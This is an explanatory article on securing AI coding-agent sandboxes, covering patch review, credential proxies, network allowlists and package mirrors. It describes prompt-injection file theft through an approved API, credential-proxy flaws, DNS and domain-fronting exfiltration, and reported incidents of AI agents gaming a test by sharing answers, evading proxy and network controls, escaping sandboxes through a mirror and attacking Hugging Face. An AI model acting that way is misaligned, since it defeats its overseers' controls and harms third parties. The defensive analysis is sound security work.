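Ghosh also limits what automated systems can do with a patch. Another agent on the host can start a Tracekit Box and look at the changes through an MCP server, but the server has no tool for applying them. Tracekit Box's add-on for GitHub's build service applies patches automatically, but it never allows changes to sensitive files.

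### What review can catch

Reviewers are good at noticing files that don't belong in a change. If the agent was supposed to fix a date format and the patch also adds an editor task, the extra file is suspicious even before anyone reads it. Software can help by listing sensitive files first or by rejecting them.

Harmful code in a file that does belong there is much harder to catch, like the data hidden in Lampson's bill. A small flaw in a permission check can look like an honest mistake, and reviewers may miss it entirely in a change of several thousand lines. They may also tire of reviewing, as people tire of approval prompts. Splitting the job into several small changes helps if each makes sense by itself.

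Tests can find mistakes but may miss deliberate sabotage, since harmful code can behave normally until it is in production. The agent may also have written the tests. Some of the code that will run doesn't appear in the patch. For example, upgrading a library may change one version number in the project while replacing thousands of lines of other people's code.

The sandbox's limits apply only where the agent worked, so they no longer restrict a change once colleagues approve and merge it. A build server runs the code with its own credentials, and in production the application may read the customer database and contact outside services. The application needs that access to be useful, so checks on files returning from the sandbox cannot remove it.

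### The dependency upgrade's pull request

The pull request for the spreadsheet library should change the project's list of dependencies, the lock file that records the exact version of every package, and perhaps some code that calls the library. There is no obvious reason for it to change a build file, an editor setting or a Git hook, so the company can automatically block it if it does. If the library needs a different build setup, putting that change in a separate pull request would let a colleague review it on its own.

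The lock file is hard to review because one upgrade can change hundreds of lines. The company can instead generate the file again in a fresh sandbox and compare the two. This would reveal whether the agent had substituted a different package, but not whether the library's official new version was malicious.

Until the review is finished, the developer should run the upgraded application only inside the sandbox, even to look at it in a browser. Colleagues who want to try the change need a sandbox too, because just opening the project in an editor may run code in it.

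Many build servers test a pull request before anyone has read it. Ghosh's example workflow runs the agent's code in a job that holds no secrets. A separate job, which runs none of the project's code, has permission to change the repository. The build server also needs a token to download the company's private packages, but it could download them first and remove the token before running any code from the project or its packages.

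After the merge, the new library will open real customer lists in production. The company could run the import in a separate process that has no network access or database password and passes the rows to the rest of the application. A malicious library could still read or corrupt any spreadsheet it opens, but it would have no direct way to send the names out.

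## Can an agent use a credential without holding it?

The dependency upgrade needs the company's private packages, and the package registry accepts only requests with a valid token. If the developer puts that token in the sandbox, the agent can read it and send it to someone else. Several sandboxes avoid this by keeping the token on the host, where another program adds it to the agent's requests.

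### How credentials enter a sandbox

Developers often bring credentials into the sandbox on purpose. Many tools read a key from an environment variable, which every program the agent starts normally inherits. Others read a settings file in the user's home folder, such as the one where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys. Credentials can also enter unnoticed, for example in a .env file inside a shared project folder.

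Logging in from inside the sandbox creates a new credential there. With OAuth, a common login system, the user signs in on the provider's website and the program receives a token for later use. Docker Sandboxes normally intercepts this token and gives the sandbox a stand-in. But according to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a kit (a packaged configuration for an agent) can turn that protection off. SideKernel also keeps Claude's credentials outside the sandbox, except briefly when a user first logs in to Claude from inside. According to Prasakis, SideKernel then saves the credentials in the Mac's keychain and immediately deletes them from the sandbox.

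An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) holds a user's SSH keys and signs login requests for other programs, so those programs never need the keys. Docker Sandboxes forwards the host's SSH agent into the sandbox by default. The private keys stay on the host, but Docker warns that any process in the sandbox can use the SSH agent to log in or sign data.

The other routes expose the key itself. Even if the model never sees the key, a malicious package that the agent installs can read it from the same variables and files. A thief can then use the key from any computer until it expires or its owner revokes it.

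### Why the user's consent defeated the model's defenses

In the February 2026 phishing exercise at Anthropic, an employee pasted in a researcher's prompt, and Claude sent the employee's Amazon cloud keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so this rate applies only to that prompt once a user has pasted it in, not to phishing in general.

The attacker's text arrived as the user's own message, so it would have looked like permission to a classifier like the one in auto mode. The employee had agreed only to run some setup steps, but nothing in the conversation showed that they hadn't also agreed to give away cloud keys. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

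Keeping a credential out of the sandbox is more reliable than having the model refuse to send keys to unfamiliar addresses, because nobody can trick the agent into sending a key it doesn't have. Refusing, whoever asks, would stop some attacks, but developers sometimes need to move a key to a new server, and an attacker can make an address look familiar.

### The private package token, step by step

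A credential proxy is a program outside the agent's reach that adds the real key or token to approved requests. Docker's example, which is similar to the dependency upgrade, uses private JavaScript packages in GitHub's package registry. If the company kept its packages there, the process would work as follows.

1. On the host, the developer tells Docker Sandboxes how to get the token, which registry address may receive it and which sandbox may use it.
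2. Docker Sandboxes generates a placeholder, a random string that the registry would reject. The developer puts it in an environment variable inside the sandbox, and the project's package settings refer to that variable.
3. The agent runs the package manager, which sends the registry a request with the placeholder where the token belongs.
4. The request passes through the proxy on the host. The proxy checks the address and looks for the placeholder in a particular header, one of the labeled fields at the start of a web request. It replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
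5. The registry returns the package. The proxy masks any copy of the token that it recognizes in the reply, then passes the reply to the sandbox.

The package manager needs no changes, because it treats the placeholder like any other token. If injected text causes the agent to send the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it.

In step 4, the proxy must limit where in the request it replaces the placeholder with the real key. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* described a proxy that replaced this kind of placeholder anywhere in the request. An agent could have put the placeholder in a public comment, and the proxy would have replaced it with the real key, exposing the key to anyone who read the comment. Docker Sandboxes now substitutes only in chosen headers.

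In Tracekit Box, Ghosh allows each secret's placeholder in only one header. When the proxy can read the traffic, it blocks any request with the placeholder anywhere else and records the attempt. In one of Ghosh's end-to-end checks, a test server received the real value in the correct header. In another, the proxy refused a request with the same placeholder in a different header.

Step 5 matters because some services repeat a request's headers in their error messages, which would show the agent the real token. Docker checks for the token in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that this filter can't guarantee secrecy, because a service could split the token across several fields or return it in a WebSocket message, which the filter doesn't inspect. Tracekit Box refuses WebSocket connections to any address that receives a secret.

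Even with care, a filter is hard to write correctly. Three of the nine flaws that Ghosh found by fuzzing were in Tracekit Box's filter. In one, the text that replaced a secret could combine with the characters around it to form the secret again.

### Why the proxy has to read encrypted traffic

Package managers and agents normally use HTTPS, which encrypts the whole request between the program and the website. A proxy can see which site the program is contacting but can't read or change the headers. To insert a token, the proxy has to decrypt the request, edit it and send it on through a second encrypted connection.

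To do this, the proxy impersonates the website. A program accepts a website's identity only if a certificate authority the program trusts has signed the site's certificate, so the sandbox has to trust an authority that the proxy controls. Whoever controls that authority could also impersonate other sites to programs in the sandbox and read everything the programs send to them.

Ghosh limits this power by creating a separate certificate authority for each microVM. The authority's certificates are valid only for the exact addresses that receive a secret, so programs that enforce this restriction would reject its certificate for any other site. The proxy also checks the real website's identity before sending the secret. By default, it decrypts only connections to addresses that receive a secret. In the dependency upgrade, it could therefore read requests to the private registry but not those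 to a public registry for which it holds no secret.

Docker Sandboxes also decrypts connections to the sites it inserts credentials for, according to Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes*, a guide from the maker of an alternative credential proxy. Docker Sandboxes doesn't insert credentials into unencrypted requests, which keeps the real key from crossing the internet in readable form.

Some programs accept only one particular certificate from their server, so they stop working when a proxy decrypts their traffic. Replacing a header also fails when the program never sends the secret. Amazon's cloud, whose keys the phishing exercise targeted, works this way. Its tools sign each request with the secret key, so a signature made with a placeholder would be wrong. The proxy would have to sign the request itself, or the developer would have to give the sandbox a temporary key with few permissions.

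A credential proxy is also an attractive target because it can obtain the real keys, reads private traffic, and has to interpret requests that a hostile agent may have written. Docker disclosed two flaws in its proxy in October 2026, both listed on stack.watch. In one, the proxy distinguished between capital and lowercase letters in a login server's address, although the network did not. As a result, the proxy failed to mask the real tokens after a user logged in, and code in the sandbox could receive them.

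The other flaw let code in the sandbox add its own credential to a request, beside the one the proxy inserted. Some services could then treat the request as coming from an attacker's account, and the attacker could see the data in it even though the developer's key stayed secret.

### How the designs differ

Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel and Tracekit Box all use a proxy on the host, but they cover different credentials.

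| Product | Credentials the proxy can add | Where the real value can go | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Keys for model providers, GitHub tokens and secrets the user adds | Addresses listed for each service or secret | Most stored secrets are available to every sandbox by default |
| SideKernel | Claude credentials only | Claude's service | Any other secret has to enter the sandbox |
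| Tracekit Box | Any secret that a program sends in a web request header | Exact addresses, in one header | No SSH connections, so Git has to use HTTPS |

SideKernel's design is the simplest for someone who only wants to run Claude. After approving access to the keychain, a user who has logged in on the Mac can start Claude in the sandbox without logging in again. But in the dependency upgrade, the developer would have to put the registry token inside the sandbox. The agent would then have that token while the network was fully open for the download. Prasakis plans a general store for secrets but hasn't built it.

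Docker Sandboxes covers far more services. It normally keeps keys in the operating system's protected store. On a Linux machine without one, it saves them in a file that any program running as the same user can read. It can also fetch keys from a password manager when the proxy needs them. This requires running a program on the host, so Docker tells users to keep that program and its settings out of any folder the sandbox can change. Otherwise the agent could edit the program and run its own code on the host.

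By default, Docker makes most stored secrets available to all sandboxes, but the user can limit a secret to one sandbox. The default is convenient for a model key that every agent needs, but sharing the registry token this way is unnecessary and would let an agent working on an unrelated project use it.

Ghosh compares Tracekit Box with four other agent sandboxes and says none of the four keeps keys out of the sandbox. The comparison omits Docker Sandboxes, which also keeps keys out, so a reader could wrongly conclude that only Tracekit Box offers this protection. BoxLite's *Inject secrets and harden a box* and Novita's *sandbox secret* describe the same method, replacing a placeholder with the real value in traffic leaving the sandbox. Ghosh acknowledges that other systems have had each of Tracekit Box's main features, and presents their combination as new.

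### What an agent can do without the key

If the employee in Anthropic's exercise had used a proxy that could sign requests to Amazon's cloud, the attacker could not have obtained the keys through the prompt, but could still have used it to tell Claude to delete a database or make private files public. The proxy would have signed those requests like any others.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this kind of failure through a mostly true story from a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

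Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It held permissions from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. An agent with access to the developer's accounts is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's bug report, because it may follow the stranger's instructions using the developer's permissions.

A credential proxy can make this confusion harder to notice, because it adds the token to every request that meets its rules, regardless of who caused the request. An attacker can use a model key to run computation at its owner's expense. A coding agent can delete a colleague's branch without seeing the GitHub token that permits it. It can also use a forwarded SSH agent to sign a commit, which then appears to have the developer's approval.

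Hardy's solution was to tie each permission to the thing it was for. Instead of giving the compiler a file name, the user would give it a capability, a reference to one file that also carries permission to write there. The user could not have supplied such a reference for the billing file. Placeholders partly do this, since each works only for certain addresses. But access to a web address is much broader than access to a file. The same token may be usable at one address to download a package, publish a new version and delete the old ones.

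### CVE-2026-136998: when the proxy trusted the wrong list

The proxy can also be the confused deputy. On November 30, 2026, Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, disclosed a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could send real keys to an attacker. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes how a third-party kit could get one legitimate approval from the developer and abuse it in a later update.

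A kit specifies which addresses should receive a credential. Since version 0.43.0, released in September, Docker Sandboxes had asked users to approve the credential and the addresses, and had saved their answer. But when the proxy later handled a request, it checked only that an approval existed for the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub. It then used the addresses in the current version of the kit without comparing them with the ones the user had approved.

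The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes Kennedy's test, which used a dummy key and a server on Kennedy's own machine. The user approved the first version of the kit, which listed only Anthropic's address. The next version listed the test server, and the proxy sent the key there without Docker Sandboxes showing a new prompt. The updated kit could also add the server to the network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist would not have protected the key.

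According to Docker's description of the flaw, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the user must have already approved the service and must then start a sandbox with the modified kit. The attacker also needs control of the kit, either by writing it or by taking over someone else's. An injected instruction in a README would not be enough by itself. The kits included with Docker Sandboxes don't use this approval process, and Kennedy found that a third-party kit couldn't be disguised as one of them.

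Kennedy tested only one service, but 13 built-in integrations used the same code. The flaw affected macOS, Windows and Linux. By December 1, nobody had reported a real attack. Kennedy rated the flaw's severity 6.9 out of 10 and Docker rated it 5.6 on the same scale, partly because they disagreed over whether to count harm to the account behind the stolen key. That is most of the harm to the developer, since the stolen key could be the one that every sandbox on the machine uses, and a typical GitHub token would let the attacker change the developer's repositories.

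Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. Its *Manage credentials* documentation previously described the saved list as a record of approved addresses, but now describes it as controlling where the proxy can send the key. If a kit asks for more addresses, the user now has to approve them.

SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their approvals and replace their keys if they find suspicious activity. Such activity may be hard to find, because the log listed the connection as allowed but didn't record that the proxy had added a key. Anyone who updated a third-party kit while using an affected version should probably replace the keys that kit could use, even if the log looks normal. Tracekit Box makes suspicious activity easier to find by recording the name and destination of every secret the proxy uses, but never its value.

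### Limiting what a token can do

A proxy makes a credential harder to steal, but the harm from a theft or a confused agent depends on what the credential permits. The registry token should only let the agent download packages. Docker's example calls for a GitHub token that can read packages, but it gets the token from the developer's GitHub command-line tool. If the developer already uses that tool for other work, its token may permit much more. The proxy would send that token only to the package registry, but the agent could still publish a malicious package there if the token allowed it.

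A separate, read-only token avoids this problem. Anthropic makes a similar point about databases, saying that a company can use an agent with read-only access in many more places than one that can change live data.

Early expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. It helps most when someone finds the token later, for instance in an old log or a forgotten copy of a sandbox. It does little against an automated attack, which can use a token within seconds.

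Fetching a token frequently doesn't make it short-lived. By default, Docker Sandboxes caches fetched service keys for 55 minutes and then runs the user's command again, but that command may return the same token for months. The service that issued the token has to enforce the expiry date.

The developer should also be able to cancel the agent's access without losing their own. In Claude Cowork's original design, the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine received a weaker token for each session, which Anthropic could revoke separately. A hostile agent could have copied this token because it entered the sandbox, but it would have been much less useful to an attacker than the user's own login. SideKernel shares one Claude login between the Mac and the sandbox. This is more convenient, but canceling the login for one would probably cancel it for both.

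Separate tokens also make investigations easier. If the agent uses the developer's token, investigators can't tell from the registry's log whether the agent or the developer downloaded a package. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act under the user's, and suggests the answer may be a mixture. For a job as limited as the dependency upgrade, a separate token provides most of the benefit of a separate identity without a new account.

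The developer could create a read-only registry token that expires the next day, and bind it to the registry's address and this one sandbox. The agent doesn't need a GitHub token, because the developer can review the changes and open the pull request from the host. The developer can also turn off SSH agent forwarding, which the coding agent doesn't need. With these limits, a hostile agent couldn't steal the registry token or publish packages with it. It could still download every private package the token covers, which would put the company's source code in the sandbox along with the customer's spreadsheet.

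## How does data leave through approved network destinations?

Even with a read-only token, a hostile agent in the dependency upgrade could gather the company's private code and the customer's spreadsheet in one sandbox. An egress allowlist stops the agent from sending them to a stranger's server, but does much less to stop it from sending them to a stranger's account on an approved server.

### From name lookup to connection

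To download a file from a registry, a package manager first looks up the registry's name in DNS to get its IP address, then connects to that address. With HTTPS, the package manager's first message normally names the site in a field called the Server Name Indication (SNI), because one server may host many sites. The two sides then agree on keys and encrypt everything that follows.

An allowlist has to cover all of these steps. Vercel, a cloud company that offers microVM sandboxes, runs its filter on the host, where code in the sandbox can't change it. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explains that the host automatically redirects name lookups and outgoing connections through this filter. The filter checks each lookup against the list of permitted names. When a program opens a connection, the filter checks the SNI against the same list and the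 numeric address against separate rules for address ranges. It forwards ordinary permitted connections without decrypting them.

A network policy that lists both domain names and IP address ranges can give the sandbox more access than the user intended. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation, a program can reach any address in a permitted range, regardless of which domain names are listed. If the policy permits only address ranges, the program can also look up any domain name.

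An empty list of allowed sites can also have different effects in different products. Vercel blocks all traffic when the list is empty. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in Anthropic's open-source sandbox software, which failed to enforce its network limits properly when the user had listed no sites, though that user probably wanted to block everything. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16.

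The limits have to apply to every part of the agent that uses the network. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes two sets of controls for the older sessions that run on the user's device. The virtual machine filters traffic from the code it runs, while a separate permission system covers the host program that fetches web pages. In cloud sessions, both parts run in one sandbox, and all traffic leaves through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, which is easier to check than two separate exits.

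### What a filter can see of encrypted traffic

A filter that doesn't decrypt a connection can see only the site's name and address, the connection's timing, and roughly how much data went each way, so it can't tell whose account the program used.

The name can also be misleading. The program names the site again inside the encrypted connection, in a field called the Host header, and a hostile program can put a different name there. If the same infrastructure serves both sites and accepts the mismatch, the request reaches a site that isn't on the list. This technique is called domain fronting. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but its own filter doesn't block them by default. Vercel recommends allowing narrow, single-purpose names whose servers don't host other sites.

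A proxy that decrypts the traffic can correct the Host header and inspect the rest of the request. Vercel decrypts traffic only for sites where the customer's rules require it. Cloudflare (2026) announced a similar feature in April, with a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. Decryption allows much finer rules, but it breaks programs that reject the proxy's certificate.

### The upload to an attacker's Anthropic account

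In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how to steal files through a site on Cowork's allowlist. The site was Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude and which Cowork needs in order to work.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage through the Files API. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the attacker could then retrieve the files from that account.

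The attacker supplied the key, so keeping the user's credentials out of the sandbox would not have prevented this. The theft would also have been hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that when injected text leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

Anthropic describes the case as a risk it missed. PromptArmor blamed isolation flaws in Claude's code execution environment that were already known but unresolved. If that is right, Anthropic had some warning before it released Cowork.

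Anthropic came to see the allowlist as a set of capability grants rather than a filter on destinations, because each entry gives the agent every function the destination offers. Cowork needed Anthropic's API to reach the model, but the same entry also let it upload files to anyone's Anthropic account. Similarly, a sandbox that is allowed to contact a code-hosting service to download a library can usually also post to it, and an attacker can open an account there.

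Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy in the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to the API and passes on only requests with the session token issued to that machine. The proxy therefore rejects requests that use a key an attacker has hidden in a file. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, because such a fetch could also carry data out.

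The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program. It is more exposed there than it would be on the host, because code that took over the virtual machine's kernel, as in the SharedRoot attack, could presumably bypass it. The proxy for the newer cloud sessions avoids that weakness by running outside the sandbox, but Anthropic's overview mentions only limits on destinations, not a check on whose account a request uses.

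### Data in name lookups

A sandbox can leak data without opening a connection to the recipient. When a program looks up a domain name, the request often ends up at a DNS server run by the domain's owner. A hostile program can put a piece of data into a name under the attacker's domain, so the lookup delivers the data to the attacker.

Check Point found this kind of gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, and OpenAI patched it in February 2026. The agent in OpenAI's training sandbox that contacted an outside chatbot also used DNS, and no attacker was involved.

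The remedy is to apply the allowlist to DNS lookups as well as connections, as Vercel does when a policy lists domain names. Lookups for unlisted names then never leave the sandbox. Turning DNS off also works, but programs then need a proxy to look up website addresses for them.

### Websites that accept edits through read requests

Some sandboxes let an agent read the web but not write to it, usually by allowing only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page, and blocking POST requests, which submit data. By convention, a GET request shouldn't change anything on a website, but sites don't have to follow that convention.

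TNW's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a timed test in which many OpenAI agents looked up statistics on the web. In May 2026, the agents discovered an old wiki that accepted edits through GET requests, which normally only retrieve pages, and began using it as a message board. Agents that were ahead in the test posted answers for those behind. Four researchers published a record of about 18,000 posts on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

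The agents were sharing test answers, not secrets, but they could have posted a password the same way. No automated system caught them. The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on June 2, and the posting continued until June 22.

The same agents also found that the proxy allowed POST requests to a cloud storage service but recognized the service only by the ending of its domain name. The agents could control where names led on their own machine, so they could make a name with an approved ending lead to a different site. Four other agents reproduced the method within twenty minutes of one agent posting it. A proxy can prevent this bypass by looking up each name itself and connecting only to the address it finds.

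Limiting an agent to GET requests is a weak defense against leaks, even when every site follows the convention that GET requests only retrieve data. The agent can put the user's data in the URL it requests, and the site's owner receives that URL. The limit mainly protects websites from unwanted changes. To protect the user's files, the sandbox also has to restrict which sites the agent can contact.

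### Approved servers that contact other servers

An approved server can pass data to someone else without its operator intending it. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that in October the security startup AIR published such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox. AIR found that a specially made certificate could make an approved server send a request to an attacker's server, and that this request could carry data out. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so its traffic looked normal.

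Vercel had not fixed the flaw when Smalley's article appeared on October 13. AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix it. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this explanation comes only from AIR. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

If the sandbox's proxy decrypted the connection, it would probably receive the agent's certificate instead of passing it to the server. Decrypting every connection might therefore close this route, but it would break programs that reject the proxy's certificate. The companies that run the approved servers could also change how they check certificates, but there are many such companies.

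Other services are designed to contact outside servers. Ghosh warns that a public service for Go packages fetches code from whatever site a package's name refers to. An agent whose sandbox allows this service can therefore send data to a site it chooses. The only remedy Ghosh offers is a shorter allowlist.

### Tracekit Box's network checks

Ghosh designed Tracekit Box to close several of these gaps. For each connection, its proxy on the host works through the following checks.

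1. It checks whether the site is on the allowlist. An ordinary entry covers only the standard web ports, so it doesn't also open other services on the same server.
2. If the site is listed, the host looks up its address. The host doesn't look up an unlisted site yet, because the name itself could carry data to the domain's owner.
3. The proxy refuses addresses on private networks, the host's own addresses, and cloud metadata services, which can give programs on a cloud machine its credentials. It does this even for listed sites, so an approved name can't lead into the company's internal systems.
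4. The signer allows or refuses the connection and records its decision.
5. If the site is unlisted, a person on the host also has to approve it. Only then does the host look up the name and check the address.
6. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked. If it looked the name up again, an attacker who controlled the domain could return a different address.
7. For HTTPS, the proxy checks that the SNI matches the site the program asked for before it passes on any data. It refuses connections that encrypt the SNI, because it can't check them.

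The SNI check prevents a program from requesting one site from the proxy and naming another in the handshake. It doesn't cover the Host header on connections that the proxy doesn't decrypt.

In Ghosh's end-to-end tests, a request to an unlisted site failed when nobody approved it, a package installed normally from the Python registry, and the proxy refused a cloud metadata address. But two of the nine flaws Ghosh found by fuzzing involved addresses the proxy should have refused. On many cloud machines, the user also has to enter the host's public address by hand because Tracekit Box can't detect it.

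The approval step may not work well against a persistent agent. Up to 16 requests can wait at once, and the agent can create 30 a minute, far more than a person can judge. The signer's warnings don't help much. In Ghosh's demonstration, its default rules flagged all 39 connections it considered, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the warnings which ones deserved attention.

The checks also stop some programs from working properly. Tracekit Box supports only HTTP and HTTPS, so programs can't use SSH or synchronize their clocks over the network. Some tools based on Chromium, the software Google Chrome is built on, may fail because they encrypt the SNI.

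The main limit, which Ghosh acknowledges, is that Tracekit Box controls whom the agent may contact but not what it sends them. The Cowork attack would apparently still work, because Anthropic's API would be on the allowlist, its address would be public and the SNI would match. The proxy blocks misuse of the user's real key and of its placeholder, but this attack uses the attacker's own key. If the user had registered an Anthropic key with Tracekit Box, the proxy would at least record the path and size of the request, so someone could discover the upload later.

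### Allowing sites, requests or accounts

Narrower network rules leave fewer ways out, but they take more work to write and maintain.

| What the sandbox allows | How data could still leave | What work it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic, including name lookups | In the files the agent hands back | Installing packages, downloading code, calling a model from inside the sandbox |
| Any request to listed sites | Through any account or function at those sites, or through their servers to others | Research on unlisted sites, and downloads that redirect to them |
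| Particular requests to listed sites | Inside the permitted requests | Programs that reject the proxy's certificate, or whose requests change after an update |
| Requests under one account | To anyone who can read that account | Jobs that need several accounts, as well as programs that reject the proxy's certificate |

Blocking all network access is the simplest choice for code that already has what it needs. But Tuttle points out that an agent may have to download a repository, install a dependency, query a database or upload its results. Vercel lets the user change the network policy while the sandbox is running, so a job can install its packages and then lose network access. By default, though, Vercel's sandboxes have unrestricted internet access.

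Allowing whole sites suits most development work, since the list can be short and most tools need no changes. A sandbox can also restrict each site to particular programs. NVIDIA's *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* describes this feature in the company's OpenShell sandbox. The sandbox could then let a package manager contact the registry but block an unknown script from doing so. This protects better against stray programs than against the agent itself, because an agent that can run the package manager can also choose what it requests.

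Firewall rules that apply only to certain requests are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a customer can write a rule that adds a credential to some requests, but all other requests still go to the site unchanged, possibly with an attacker's key. To block them, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't match. These rules also don't work on connections to Postgres databases, where the customer has to rely on the database's own permissions.

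The Cowork attack suggests that which account receives the data can matter more than the type of request. A proxy that allowed all uploads to Anthropic's API, but always replaced the API key with the user's own, would have sent the stolen files to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read them. The proxy would also have to reject any second credential in the request. Docker's proxy failed to do this, which caused one of the flaws that Docker disclosed in October.

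A company can write its own proxy to enforce rules that the product doesn't support. Vercel can forward selected requests to such a proxy, along with a token that identifies the sandbox. The proxy could remove customers' names from requests or reject uploads above a certain size. But it can recognize only the kinds of data it has been configured to detect, and an agent can rewrite or encode a name. The company would also be responsible for a new piece of security software, which could itself let data out, as Anthropic's own proxy did with the files in Cowork.

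For the dependency upgrade, the company could allow only download requests to the two registries, with its own read-only token for the private one. The agent then couldn't publish a package containing the customers' names. It could still send a customer's name to the public registry by requesting a package with that name. The registry's operator would receive that request, but an attacker normally would not. The connection to the model needs an account check like the one Anthropic added to Cowork.

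### Preview ports

An allowlist applies only to traffic from the sandbox. When the developer previews the upgraded application, the page can make the host's browser contact other websites, and those requests bypass the sandbox's filter. If the page displayed the customer list, it could leak the names even if the sandbox had no network access.

The page might also send requests to other programs on the developer's computer, some of which trust any request from the same machine. Anthropic's advice to be cautious about loading project settings also covers these requests.

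The safest way to preview the application is in a browser inside the sandbox, under the same network limits, while the developer views screenshots. This is slow for work that needs a lot of clicking. A separate browser profile with no saved logins is more convenient, and restricting it to the preview address, where possible, makes it safer. The developer should also make the preview's port available only on their own computer and close it afterwards.

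Tracekit Box avoids the problem because it has no channel for a preview port, so a browser on the host can't open an application in the microVM. To check the customer's spreadsheet, the developer would have to run the import from a script inside the sandbox and read its output.

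## What risks come with package mirrors and tool servers?

An agent can install packages with only one entry on its allowlist, a package mirror. A mirror is an internal server that downloads packages from public registries, stores copies and serves them to machines without internet access. Tool servers similarly connect the sandbox to other services, such as a database or a bug tracker. Both can do things the sandbox can't, so an agent that takes control of either one can do those things too.

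### Why a mirror can reach more than the sandbox

OpenAI used mirrors in its research sandboxes so that agents could install packages more reliably and with less direct access to the outside. A company can also use a mirror to keep out packages it hasn't approved.

When a sandbox requests a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror usually fetches it from the internet, so it needs the connection that the sandbox lacks. The public Go package service that Ghosh warns about works this way. A mirror also stores files, which may remain available to other sandboxes later. It often serves many sandboxes at once, so a bad file can spread far beyond the job that introduced it.

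GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that if code in a sandbox can take over an allowlisted destination, it can reach whatever that destination can reach. This goes further than Anthropic's view that each allowlist entry grants access to the destination's functions, because a flaw in a package mirror can add functions its operator never meant to offer.

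### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their research sandboxes through a package mirror and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The mirror ran JFrog's Artifactory, and OpenAI provided it only for installing packages.

The trouble began during training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the mirror, but left a file on the mirror. On May 12, an agent that was missing a different file left a note there asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. They didn't need a security flaw to do this, because they shared a login that let them store files. On May 26, agents exploited a flaw to make the mirror fetch material from the internet for them.

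OpenAI missed several chances to intervene. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the mirror during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the mirror, and responders investigating the overload discovered that agents had taken it over.

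OpenAI rebuilt the mirror on July 5 and 6. It removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the functions that agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. At first, attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed. But just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online, an agent reached the internet again. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board that used folder names instead of files.

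The repair closed the routes that the responders knew about, but the sandboxes still shared a mirror, the mirror could still contact the internet, and its software had other undiscovered flaws. The leaders of the response also hadn't recognized that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The model behind most of the later activity had trained while the first message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI found that the model's attempts to probe the systems around it became more common during part of that training.

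JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praises the speed of the repair and says OpenAI had every fix installed within two days of the "first security event". Those two days must be counted from July, since agents had been reaching the internet through the mirror since May. Fast patching is worthwhile, but here the fixes contained the agents for only about as long as the patching had taken.

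On July 9, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls stopped it, so it went through the mirror instead. Between July 10 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems using flaws in those systems and credentials that people had exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

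METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board from July 8 to 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

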